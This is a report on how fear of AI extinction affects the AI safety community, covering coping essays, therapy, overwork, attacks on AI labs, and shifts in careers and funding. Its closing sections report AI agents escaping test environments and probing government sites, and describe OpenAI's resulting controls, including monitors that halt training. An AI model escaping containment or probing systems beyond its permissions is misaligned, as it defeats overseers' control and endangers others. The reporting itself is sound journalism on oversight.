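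Such a number is easy to produce but hard to check. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. If each of them lost an eighth of their output and nobody else lost any, total output would fall by 6.5% (0.52 × 0.125). If "moderately" meant a loss of 5%, the total loss would be under 3%, and if it meant a quarter, the total would be 13%. Nobody has measured the actual loss, so plausible guesses can produce any figure in the model's range. The survey's problems also affect the estimate.

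Organisations that described themselves as working on AI safety had 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, by one estimate, so a loss of 6.5% would equal the work of about 70 people. That figure makes the case for spending money on the problem look stronger than it is, because it rests on a comparison with a nonexistent workforce that has no psychological difficulties. A fairer comparison would be with similar professionals in other fields, who also lose time to stress. The belief that so much is at stake also brings people into AI safety and makes them work hard. Without it, some researchers might feel less guilt, but others might leave, so the belief's net effect on output could be positive even if the distress it causes is real.

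## What norms communities have adopted to cope with fear

Many people on LessWrong responded to "Death with Dignity" in April 2022 by posting advice on how to live with the expectation that AI will kill everyone. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected such posts the same month in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and updated the collection a year later. Their ideal was for readers to face the facts and stay well even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. The posts mostly describe what worked for one person. Some recommend restraint in what readers do, others suggest changes in how they live with the belief, and one offered readers a way to leave the conversation.

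### Think for yourself and don't act alone

In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, the LessWrong user Ruby advised readers to reach their own conclusions, be kind to themselves, avoid acting hastily or alone, take their time finding a way to help, and look for a way of coping that suits them. Ruby added that any way of coping should keep people in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable.

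The warning against rash decisions suits people who have just changed their minds. Someone who became convinced of doom within two weeks may be less convinced a month later, and a job or marriage they gave up in the meantime could be hard to get back.

Acting alone carries a different risk, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 frightened people each consider the same drastic, harmful act, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If anyone who favours the act goes ahead alone, the chance that somebody does it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If three people had to agree first, the chance would fall to about 8%. These figures assume that the 20 judge independently, so requiring agreement gives less protection to a group of friends who have all read the same posts.

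### Accept the belief and live well with it

In the later *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby stood by the six points but didn't think they fully answered how to bear the expectation that everyone will die within a decade or two. Ruby had become a parent by then and wasn't sure the child would reach adolescence. The closest comparison Ruby could find was having a terminally ill relative, except that everybody has the illness.

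Ruby recommends tolerating sadness and fear, which means accepting the feelings without accepting the situation that caused them. People often try to feel better by distracting themselves or by believing something more pleasant than the evidence supports, and Ruby rejects both. A person can enjoy a meal while grieving, and in Ruby's experience grief recedes sooner when people don't fight it. The approach borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which patients learn to make room for painful feelings while pursuing what they value.

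Ruby also describes how gloom can distort a forecast. People find uncertainty so unpleasant that they may raise their p(doom) just to feel more certain. Giving up hope also makes the next piece of bad news hurt less. Depression seems to make all of a person's predictions more negative. A reader who follows this advice should therefore recheck the belief from time to time as well as accept it.

In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), Duncan Sabien tries to find a source of stability that doesn't depend on humanity's survival. He used to tell middle-school pupils not to make their happiness depend on what someone else thinks. A child who can't feel settled until her parents admit they were unfair may wait forever if they are stubborn. Sabien applies the same reasoning to AI, using a psychological model in which people feel all right only while they have a plan they expect to succeed. A plan that requires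 humanity to survive may fail whatever one person does, but a person can still succeed in doing their best in the circumstances. Sabien thinks his own efforts will very probably come to nothing, and still describes himself as okay.

He adds that good years count even if they end. Whether or not the occupation of Afghanistan was worth it, girls there went to school for nearly two decades before the Taliban returned.

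Logan Strohl, Sabien's spouse, replied that the essay sounded rather self-deceptive. Strohl cited Kierkegaard's thought experiment about a man in love with a princess he can never marry. The man could decide that the brewer's rich widow is just as good a match, but he would feel better only because he had stopped valuing what he wanted. Someone who redefines victory as "I did my best" may likewise feel better only because they have stopped valuing human survival.

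Sabien answered that he goes on valuing things he can't have, such as being twelve again with unbreakable bones and telekinesis. Later in the exchange, he wrote that he was "actually just wrong here". He now thought people should be ready to imitate another of Kierkegaard's characters, the knight of infinite resignation, who accepts that he will never have the princess and keeps loving her anyway. In this revised view, doing one's best can keep a person steady, but it doesn't make up for losing everyone.

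Gretta Duleba wrote the companion essay, *Another Way to Be Okay*, in parallel with Sabien's. She recommends sorting fears by what one can control and grieving for the rest a little at a time, since few people can take it in all at once. She also gives readers permission to work on something other than AI. She helps people with relationships and sex, which does nothing about AI, but she finds meaning in making the world a little more worth saving. One reader agreed with much of this but was still not okay. He envied his wife, who had never heard of these ideas, and he was thinking of leaving LessWrong for good.

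Ruby and Duleba recommend a roughly ordinary life to people who expect AI to end the world, so living one is poor evidence of doubt. People who follow this advice can still look insincere. A reader of *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, a blog post about a magazine article on the subject, wondered whether the article's interviewees truly expected the end of the world, because the changes they had made to their lives seemed mundane.

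### Refuse to make it a drama about yourself

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping. He suspects that many of them want a story about a tortured soul, and he answers that he has "a great distaste for drama". In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he writes that the man who goes mad because he foresees the apocalypse is a boring and predictable character, and he declines to play him. He also thinks a person can simply decide to stay sane, though, as the title suggests, he expects few readers to find his methods useful.

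The advice makes some sense. If people learn from films and social media that a sane person who saw the danger would break down, they may treat breaking down as proof that they have understood it. Earlier generations lived with a high risk of early death without anyone online telling them they must be traumatised.

It doesn't help people whose distress doesn't come from drama. One commenter had been reading *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, at bedtime and sleeping badly. He didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did, and he slept well again when he stopped reading it. He hadn't been playing a role, since he hadn't noticed that he was anxious.

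### The dispute over "Here's the Exit"

In late 2022, a LessWrong user called Valentine published "Here's the Exit", which Scammell and DivineMango include in their collection and label controversial. Fear of AI had consumed him in 2015 and 2016, and he had escaped it only after a breakdown. He now saw the same thing happening to others.

Valentine argued that a racing heart and quick breathing prepare people to act within minutes, but no one can prevent an AI catastrophe by running or fighting. Someone in that state while reading a forum is therefore, in his words, "not perceiving reality accurately". He concluded that the fear must have another source, usually an older pain that the person can't bear to feel. In his account, thinking hard about AI covers up the pain without addressing its cause, so the pain returns and the person goes back to thinking about AI. Valentine called this an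 addiction. He advised people to get "sober" by repeatedly turning their attention from their thoughts to what they feel in their bodies, slowly and kindly.

He insisted that AI risk might be real, but wrote that the facts and arguments were beside the point. He said that people in this state would only make the problem worse by working on it, and that the need to ask "what about the real AI problem?" came from the addiction.

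Some readers recognised themselves or their friends in the post. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said it would have been tremendously good advice for their former self. Another had spiralled badly in 2018 and wished they had read it then. A third described two friends who had panic attacks about the environment. He thought they were ill for other reasons and didn't see a doctor because worry about the planet gave them a respectable explanation.

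Others replied that the description didn't fit them at all, even though they believed AI was likely to wipe out humanity. They didn't want the people they loved to die. Several objected that Valentine's argument could explain away any disagreement. He could tell a football fan that her love of the team was an addiction to suffering, and if she disagreed, he could blame the addiction. One critic called this way of disarming readers "gaslighty". Valentine answered that he was only trying to offer a way out to people who felt trapped, not to make a rigorous case.

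A belief can come from past pain and still be true. A man whose father died of a heart attack may worry about his own heart for that reason, but a doctor would still need to examine him. Some people who are calm about AI may likewise be avoiding a thought they couldn't bear, which wouldn't by itself make them wrong.

Bodily alarm is also weak evidence that someone has misperceived their situation. One commenter imagined a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds a five-digit code. At one attempt a second, he needs up to 28 hours. His survival doesn't depend on what he does in the next few minutes, but his fear is reasonable. Another commenter answered that panic would only slow him down. That is true, but it doesn't show that he has misjudged his situation.

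One commenter, who liked much of the post, disputed its practical claim that frightened people can't do useful work on AI. The commenter thought that nearly all important work in history had been done by people still coming to terms with their emotions. Others had seen "I must heal first" paralyse people just as thoroughly as fear of AI. Valentine said he meant only this one pattern of fear, and that it might be enough for people to notice it and stop letting it guide what they do.

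Someone suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one in a state of doom and the other sober, and comparing their progress. A study could also test Valentine's claim that some fear of AI comes from older pain. Researchers would treat frightened people for earlier distress without discussing AI, and compare them with people still waiting for treatment. If the treated group's fear of AI fell, Valentine would be right. If their fear fell but their estimates of the risk didn't change, those estimates evidently didn't depend on the distress.

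### When weighing the evidence doesn't help

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, often includes an exercise in weighing evidence. The patient writes down a frightening thought, such as "I'll be fired because of that typo", lists what supports it and what doesn't, and arrives at a more balanced view. This works when the fear is exaggerated and the patient has never examined it.

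A therapist may ask an alignment researcher to list the evidence for her fear when she has already spent years examining it. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, her therapist probably knows less about the subject and can't honestly tell her she is mistaken. The exercise then becomes a debate about AI risk, and she may leave feeling that nobody can help. For someone who already checks the news compulsively, listing the evidence again can be another form of checking.

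In such cases, therapists can work on how the patient responds to the probability without disputing the probability itself. One method is exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Ruby recommends in the *Slow Guide* for people who can't stop thinking about doom. A patient might read an upsetting article about AI and then resist checking X or asking a friend for reassurance. The anxiety may fade by itself, and even if it doesn't, she learns that she can stand it. Acceptance and commitment therapy has a similar aim. Some therapists also have patients put off worrying until a fixed half-hour each day. These methods belong to the same broad family as the evidence exercise, so a person who found that exercise useless needn't give up on cognitive behavioural therapy.

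Weighing the evidence can still help. Even if the researcher is right about AI, she may be wrong to believe that she is a fraud, or that taking an evening off would make her responsible for the outcome. Depression also makes predictions more pessimistic, so someone who raised her estimate of the risk to 90% while depressed has reason to reconsider it when she feels better. Trials support these therapies for anxiety disorders, but people with a well-informed fear of extinction may respond differently.

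### Courses, groups and gatherings

Organised support includes directories of therapists who know the field, which save patients from spending their first sessions explaining AI risk or persuading the therapist that it isn't a delusion. Peer groups let people talk to others who share the worry, which they may be unable to do at home. One reader of Duleba's essay asked whether any such group existed online, because just seeing that they weren't alone would help a great deal.

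Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, runs courses for people in effective altruism and related fields. Participants reported gaining 4 to 8 working hours a week. If that is right, the courses would quickly justify the time and money spent on them, but self-reports are poor evidence. People tend to enrol when things are going badly. Suppose a participant's useful hours vary between 25 and 35 a week, and she signs up during a stretch of 25. When she returns to her average of 30, she will have gained five hours even if the course did nothing. People who liked the course are also more likely to answer a survey about it, and few of them will have counted their hours beforehand. If the organisers admitted half the applicants at random and asked the rest to wait three months, the difference between the two groups would show how much of the gain came from the course. Extra working hours are also an odd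 measure of success for participants who struggle to stop working.

Gatherings bring some comfort, though nobody calls it treatment. At a Secular Solstice in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read from an essay by C. S. Lewis about the atomic bomb. Lewis pointed out that his readers were going to die anyway, many of them unpleasantly, and hoped that the bomb, if it came, would find them playing tennis or bathing the children, "not huddled together like frightened sheep". This is a good answer to fear for oneself, but less of an answer to Ruby, who grieves that nobody and nothing will be left.

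The evidence for the essays is weaker than for the courses. It consists mainly of upvotes and grateful comments, and people harmed by a post may leave without commenting. One person who already limited how much they engaged with existential risk skimmed "Here's the Exit" and felt awful and helpless. They thought it told readers not to trust themselves, which was the habit it was supposed to cure.

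### The norm that rewards overwork

Rest can look selfish to people who think each hour of their work might slightly reduce the chance of extinction. Anna Salamon, who has talked with hundreds of people as they came to take advanced AI seriously, described some who no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy hot cocoa. Others went to the beach because they thought a good effective altruist should avoid burnout, and treated the trip as an item on a to-do list.

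Scammell and DivineMango summarise another essay by Salamon, which argues that it makes sense to "borrow from the future" by working to exhaustion in a short emergency with a known end. She accepts that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but thinks most people would achieve less by burning out now than by working at a sustainable pace.

Whether a steady pace accomplishes more than overwork depends on how much time is left. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year and then collapses for six months, while a colleague works a steady 45. After 18 months, the first has worked 3,120 hours and the second 3,510. But the colleague only catches up in the 70th week, so if the decisive moment came before then, the first researcher would have done more. This is why people who expect superintelligence very soon find it hard to rest. The comparison makes overwork look better than it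 is, because it assumes the 60th hour of a week is as useful as the first. Nobody knows when the decisive moment will come, which also weakens the case for overwork.

Others have criticized the norm for different reasons. In *Please don't throw your mind away*, the writer Tsvi observed that people were giving up intellectual play to do things more relevant to alignment, and urged them to let their minds enjoy themselves. Ruby agrees, partly because playful thinking can reach ideas that urgent thinking misses. Defending rest as a way to get more done may persuade people who would accept no other reason, but it still judges rest by its use to work, which leaves people unable to enjoy it. Ruby also argues, without appealing to productivity, that if the future may never arrive, some of the good in life is worth having now. Duleba similarly advises an even mix of work and play from now on.

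Essays that recommend rest are unlikely to change the norm while managers and funders reward long hours. An employee who reads that she should rest, but sees the next grant go to a colleague who never rests, will probably conclude that long hours are still rewarded.

### Threats, attacks and norms against violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), callers had told police that a 27-year-old man was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". The man had co-founded Stop AI, a group that protests at frontier labs. He disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute during which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing the following April.

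On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. No one was hurt. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old Texan did it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to court filings quoted by Newsday (2026), he wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyers said he had been having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best". On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press (2026). The house also came under gunfire within three days of the firebombing, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities attributed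 only the first attack to hatred of AI.

Police records show several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking after losing patience with the chatbot's answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude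 AI chatbot* (2026).

The motives for these incidents vary, and some are unclear. Fear of extinction appears in the filings about the firebombing, but other incidents involved a grievance about theft or annoyance with a chatbot. Counting them all as "anti-AI threats" would overstate how often fear of AI leads to violence.

The man accused of the firebombing had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. The accused man had posted 34 messages in about two years and had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman quotes his post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."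 The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter and is PauseAI's largest funder, also condemned the attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

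Stop AI says the same man had introduced himself on its forum some months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum. It may also have ended the only conversation in which someone could have talked him out of violence, though volunteer moderators can't reasonably be expected to act as therapists.

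The groups also differ over milder forms of lawbreaking. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman she had expelled Stop AI's two founders from the movement because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore's group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Stop AI, which later removed both founders, says it has always been nonviolent.

PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants "to give people something other than violence to do". The firebombing complicates this argument because the accused had found both groups, though he was only marginally involved in each. Nobody can count the people whom a protest or a meeting with a legislator kept from violence.

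Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, draws the opposite conclusion. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even if no one calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring peaceful critics could cause resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behaviour.

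Belief in the danger is clearly a poor predictor of violence. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 38% of American adults, or roughly 100 million people, are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet only a handful of attacks are known. Weiss-Blatt could still be right that the rhetoric matters, because even a tiny increase in a tiny rate of violence can lead to deaths when so many people hear the message. This gives campaigners a reason to repeat the rule against violence whenever they describe the stakes, but it doesn't require them to understate how high they believe the stakes are.

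### Whether calm can silence warranted alarm

A community that teaches its members to be calm may miss a real emergency. This is most worrying where people treat fear itself as a symptom. If a researcher at a frontier lab says she is terrified and her friends reply that she is hallucinating or needs to heal an old wound, she may not mention it again, and they won't learn what she saw at work. Outsiders added to the pressure against voicing fear after the attack on Altman's home, when some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). PauseAI called it opportunistic to discredit a whole movement because of one man.

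Most of the coping texts guard against this danger. Ruby rules out comforting falsehoods, and Sabien claims to have faced the likely end of everything. *You will be OK* reassures young LessWrong readers by predicting that AI will most likely improve life enormously, but even it has a January 2026 addendum explaining that the title isn't a guarantee and that readers may well disagree with the forecast. Such a forecast encourages readers to argue about the evidence, while a diagnosis of the reader does not.

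Katja Grace, who later ran the AI Impacts survey of researchers, proposed norms for discussing fear in *Beyond fire alarms*, which Scammell and DivineMango quote. She advises people to practise voicing worries that embarrass them, so that others find it easier to follow, and to meet other people's fears, especially about risks, with curiosity instead of laughter. In terms of Granovetter's model, this lowers the number of people who must speak before the next person will.

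The rule against acting alone also needs a limit. It makes most sense for acts that are hard to undo, such as a firebombing. Applied to speech, it might have required Jacob Coxon to wait for his colleagues' agreement before he posted his warning, even though colleagues and critics could answer it within hours, and did.

The September alarm came from a field that had been circulating this advice for more than four years, which is some evidence that calming norms don't keep people quiet. But it can't show whether the warnings would have come sooner without the advice. Employers' disapproval and fear of ridicule may also have kept people silent.

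Alarming posts can also drive readers away. A user of the EA Forum wrote that they visited the site less because titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" were so hard to bear. The user opposed any self-censorship about the risk itself, but suggested that writers ask themselves what they want readers to do with the information. Writers can then add something for a frightened reader to do without changing their estimate of the danger.

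## How worry changes careers, funding and research priorities

To show that worry changed careers, funding or research priorities, one needs evidence that the worry came first, that the people who made the decision gave it as their reason, and that no simpler cause fits as well. The last condition matters because people misremember their motives and companies prefer to report flattering ones. If an organisation had been worried for twenty years before it changed course, worry alone doesn't explain the timing.

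### Who enters the field and who stays

Some personal decisions come close to meeting this test. The LessWrong reader who resolved in April 2022 to work on alignment credited "Death with Dignity" and a technical report. But that one comment doesn't show whether the reader went on to do the work.

MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. At its recent admission rate of 4% to 7%, that implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort.

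Many of them may have applied out of fear, but application counts don't measure motives, and pay is a simpler explanation for part of the growth. Alexander Berger, who runs the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes that people who work on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. An ambitious engineer with no fear of extinction would have good reason to apply. The figures also predate September 2026, so they can't show whether the alarm brought in more people.

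Organisers of AI safety fellowships expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. That is about twice the estimated 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations the year before. The comparison overstates the competition for jobs, because fellowships last a few months and the estimate misses many people who work in the field elsewhere. Still, employers mostly want senior people who need little supervision. Fear about AI could quickly attract many applicants, but most would be beginners who would need years to become senior researchers.

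MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. Many hold temporary posts, and the figure doesn't distinguish people who stay out of fear from those who stay because they enjoy the work or the pay. Departures are just as hard to interpret, because a retention rate counts someone who quits in despair the same as someone who finds a better job. Some departures are also moves within the field. Coefficient Giving lost several of its longest-serving AI strategists in 2025, including Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger was sad to lose them but took it as a good sign that more places now offered such work.

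### Staying in a lab or quitting

Jacob Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence that worry about AI changes careers than most career decisions are. He gave the danger as his reason, and he left before his Anthropic equity vested, so he had a financial reason to stay.

Worried employees who stay usually argue that a lab is safer with them in it. They say they can study the strongest models, argue against reckless decisions, and keep someone who cares less from taking their job. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that this reasoning helped cause the race between AI companies. If the staff of every company think their own employer is the only responsible one, all the companies may move faster than any of them would like.

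His objection applies most strongly to people who make models more capable, as he did. An alignment researcher has a better case for staying, though her work may also help her employer launch products sooner. Employees who earn millions have a reason to overrate the influence they have by staying, while those who resign publicly may enjoy the attention and overrate the good their resignation does.

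In September, the choice to leave and the choice to stay depended on each other. Coxon's thread started the argument and gave Evan Hubinger something to confirm, which he could do with authority because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic. If every worried employee had already left, nobody inside could have backed Coxon up.

### MIRI gives up on research as its main plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is nearly the opposite of its present aim. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later worked on building a research community, then on the theory of how intelligent agents reason. In 2017 it began a programme that involved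 more engineering, but in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, for two main reasons. Its staff had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They also had more hope of persuading people. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

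Other people's worry, which was new in 2023, seems to explain why MIRI turned to politics when it did. That worry came before the change, and MIRI named it as a reason. MIRI's own worry was about twenty years old, so it can't explain the timing. The failure of the research programme explains why MIRI, which had been regrouping since 2020, was looking for something else to do, but not why it chose politics over another research programme. Money seems an unlikely motive, since at the end of 2024 MIRI had reserves for about two years and was unsure who would fund it after that.

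One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement, accepting a short-term push for regulation but arguing that research remained MIRI's real strength, and that government scientists and lab managers needed better technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. On the EA Forum, most commenters welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research. That fear is reasonable, because an institution that helped found a field discourages newcomers when it says the field will probably be too slow.

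### From a six-month pause to a ban

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that MIRI's new objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments won't agree to a shutdown yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

Other campaigns also moved from a pause towards a ban. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

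A six-month pause ends on schedule whatever researchers have learned, while a conditional ban ends only when someone shows that it's safe to go on. The ban therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, and someone has to judge whether they have met it. MIRI, which would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, concedes that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to proceed.

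Campaigners say openly that they are afraid, so fear explains why the campaigns exist. It is less clear why they grew. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so part of the growth may be due to one organisation's money. Signatures are also a weak measure of commitment, because signing takes almost no effort.

### Why others kept to technical work

Many people who share MIRI's worry did not follow it into politics. MIRI itself continued to send job applicants to Redwood Research, a technical group it had helped find office space. One argument for staying in technical work is that better models have made it easier. In 2003 alignment researchers had no powerful system to study and could do little except theorise. They can now train a model to behave badly in a controlled setting, test a method for catching it and measure how often the method fails. Berger writes that stronger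 AI had made such experiments more tractable by early 2025.

Some technical groups also expect evidence to persuade people whom warnings have not convinced. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, looks for signs that a model is trying to undermine its own safety controls or those of its successor. Such a finding would be as useful to campaigners as to engineers. The same rapid progress led MIRI to give up on research as its main plan and led others to do more of it, so people whose worry has convinced them that the problem is urgent can still choose different remedies.

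### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger describes 2024 as a slow start, which makes the growth look larger. He says spending rose because experiments had become more useful and the field now lacked money and staff more than ideas. He also writes that people who expected human-level AI soon had forecast AI progress much better than he had.

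Coefficient Giving's larger budget can't by itself explain why its spending on technical AI safety grew so much faster than its other spending, so its priorities must have shifted as well. Its total giving grew by over 50%, to more than $1 billion. If the total rose from about $667 million to $1 billion, spending on everything except technical AI safety would have grown by about 36%, from $621 million to $843 million, while spending on technical safety grew by 241%. The funder had worried about AI since 2015, but it changed its view of how soon the danger might come and how much a grant could do about it.

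One later grant was larger than total spending in 2025. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, a research group called Timaeus started with $143,000 in August 2023 from four individual grantmakers, including Hubinger. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. The money may cover several years, so annual spending did not necessarily double.

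### Whether fear of extinction takes money from present harms

Critics such as Lennard say that fear of extinction diverts effort from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect among people who read alarming headlines, but the objection is stronger for staff and money, because a researcher usually has one job and a funder can spend a dollar only once. Berger admits that some of Coefficient Giving's budget decisions are still zero-sum. The organization's policy is to move money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good, so if its staff come to see AI as more dangerous, some other cause will get less than it otherwise would.

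So far, funding for the other causes has grown too. GiveWell, which recommends charities that save or improve lives cheaply, reported that Coefficient Giving had raised its commitment to $175 million for 2026. Some funding also covers both AI and health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on how advanced AI will affect health, particularly in poorer countries. The call excludes proposals to build AI tools for medicine. A critic could describe this as worry about AI spreading into the health budget, while a defender could say the money is for people who are said to be neglected in discussions of extinction.

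None of these figures covers the harms that critics usually mean, such as biased hiring software or police surveillance. A funder that left AI safety might well move to malaria or farm animals, which Coefficient Giving already funds, and that would not help people who study biased software. Those researchers may still lose out in other ways, for example if a university fills its one AI post with an alignment researcher. To find out, someone would have to compare what foundations, universities and governments spent on work on those harms before and after 2023.

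Critics also complain that fear of AI makes the industry look good, and the training programmes give them some evidence. Former MATS fellows make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies, so philanthropists are paying to train people whom rich companies then hire. The companies gain skilled workers, a reputation for taking danger seriously, and influence. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the MP Chi Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research.

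People who defend this arrangement reply that someone has to do safety work inside the companies that have the models. The employees who do it can also embarrass those companies, as they did in September. Critics are right that a company may profit from its staff's fear, but this doesn't show that the fear is unfounded or the safety work useless.

### New limits at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September 2026, 12 days after Coxon's thread, and resumed on 1 October. The pause followed an accident, so its timing alone doesn't show that public alarm caused it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had broken out of a secure test environment that weekend, even though the company had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents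 Probed Government Sites* reports that the agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways.

OpenAI had already paused training once before the public alarm. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described that pause on 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned. Like the later pause, it followed a model's escape from its test environment, but there was no public alarm at the time to explain it. The staff who stopped training may well have been frightened, but the escape explains both their fear and their decision.

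Another slowdown in August came from a rule in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires the company to strengthen its safeguards when a model may have "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out such abilities in its Astra model after internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for tightening the company's controls.

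The limits OpenAI published on 18 November also look more like a response to the accidents, in which its models had escaped, than to the alarm. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, they cover research, use inside the company and public release. Training now runs without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can order a research job's output to stop within 35 seconds.

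The alarm is a more plausible influence on what Sam Altman said in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival labs. Siddiqui linked this to viral warnings and resignations as well as to the escapes. But OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training might free some of that power, so Altman also had a commercial reason to favour the idea.

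### Outside evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, four days after the thread, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was matching a pledge by Anthropic. The timing suggests that the alarm played a part, but outside access had been growing for months. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, describes how companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

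The accidents also strengthened the case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and check whether the monitoring covers everything staff do with it. Evaluators already had good arguments for this change, and the alarm probably made it happen sooner.

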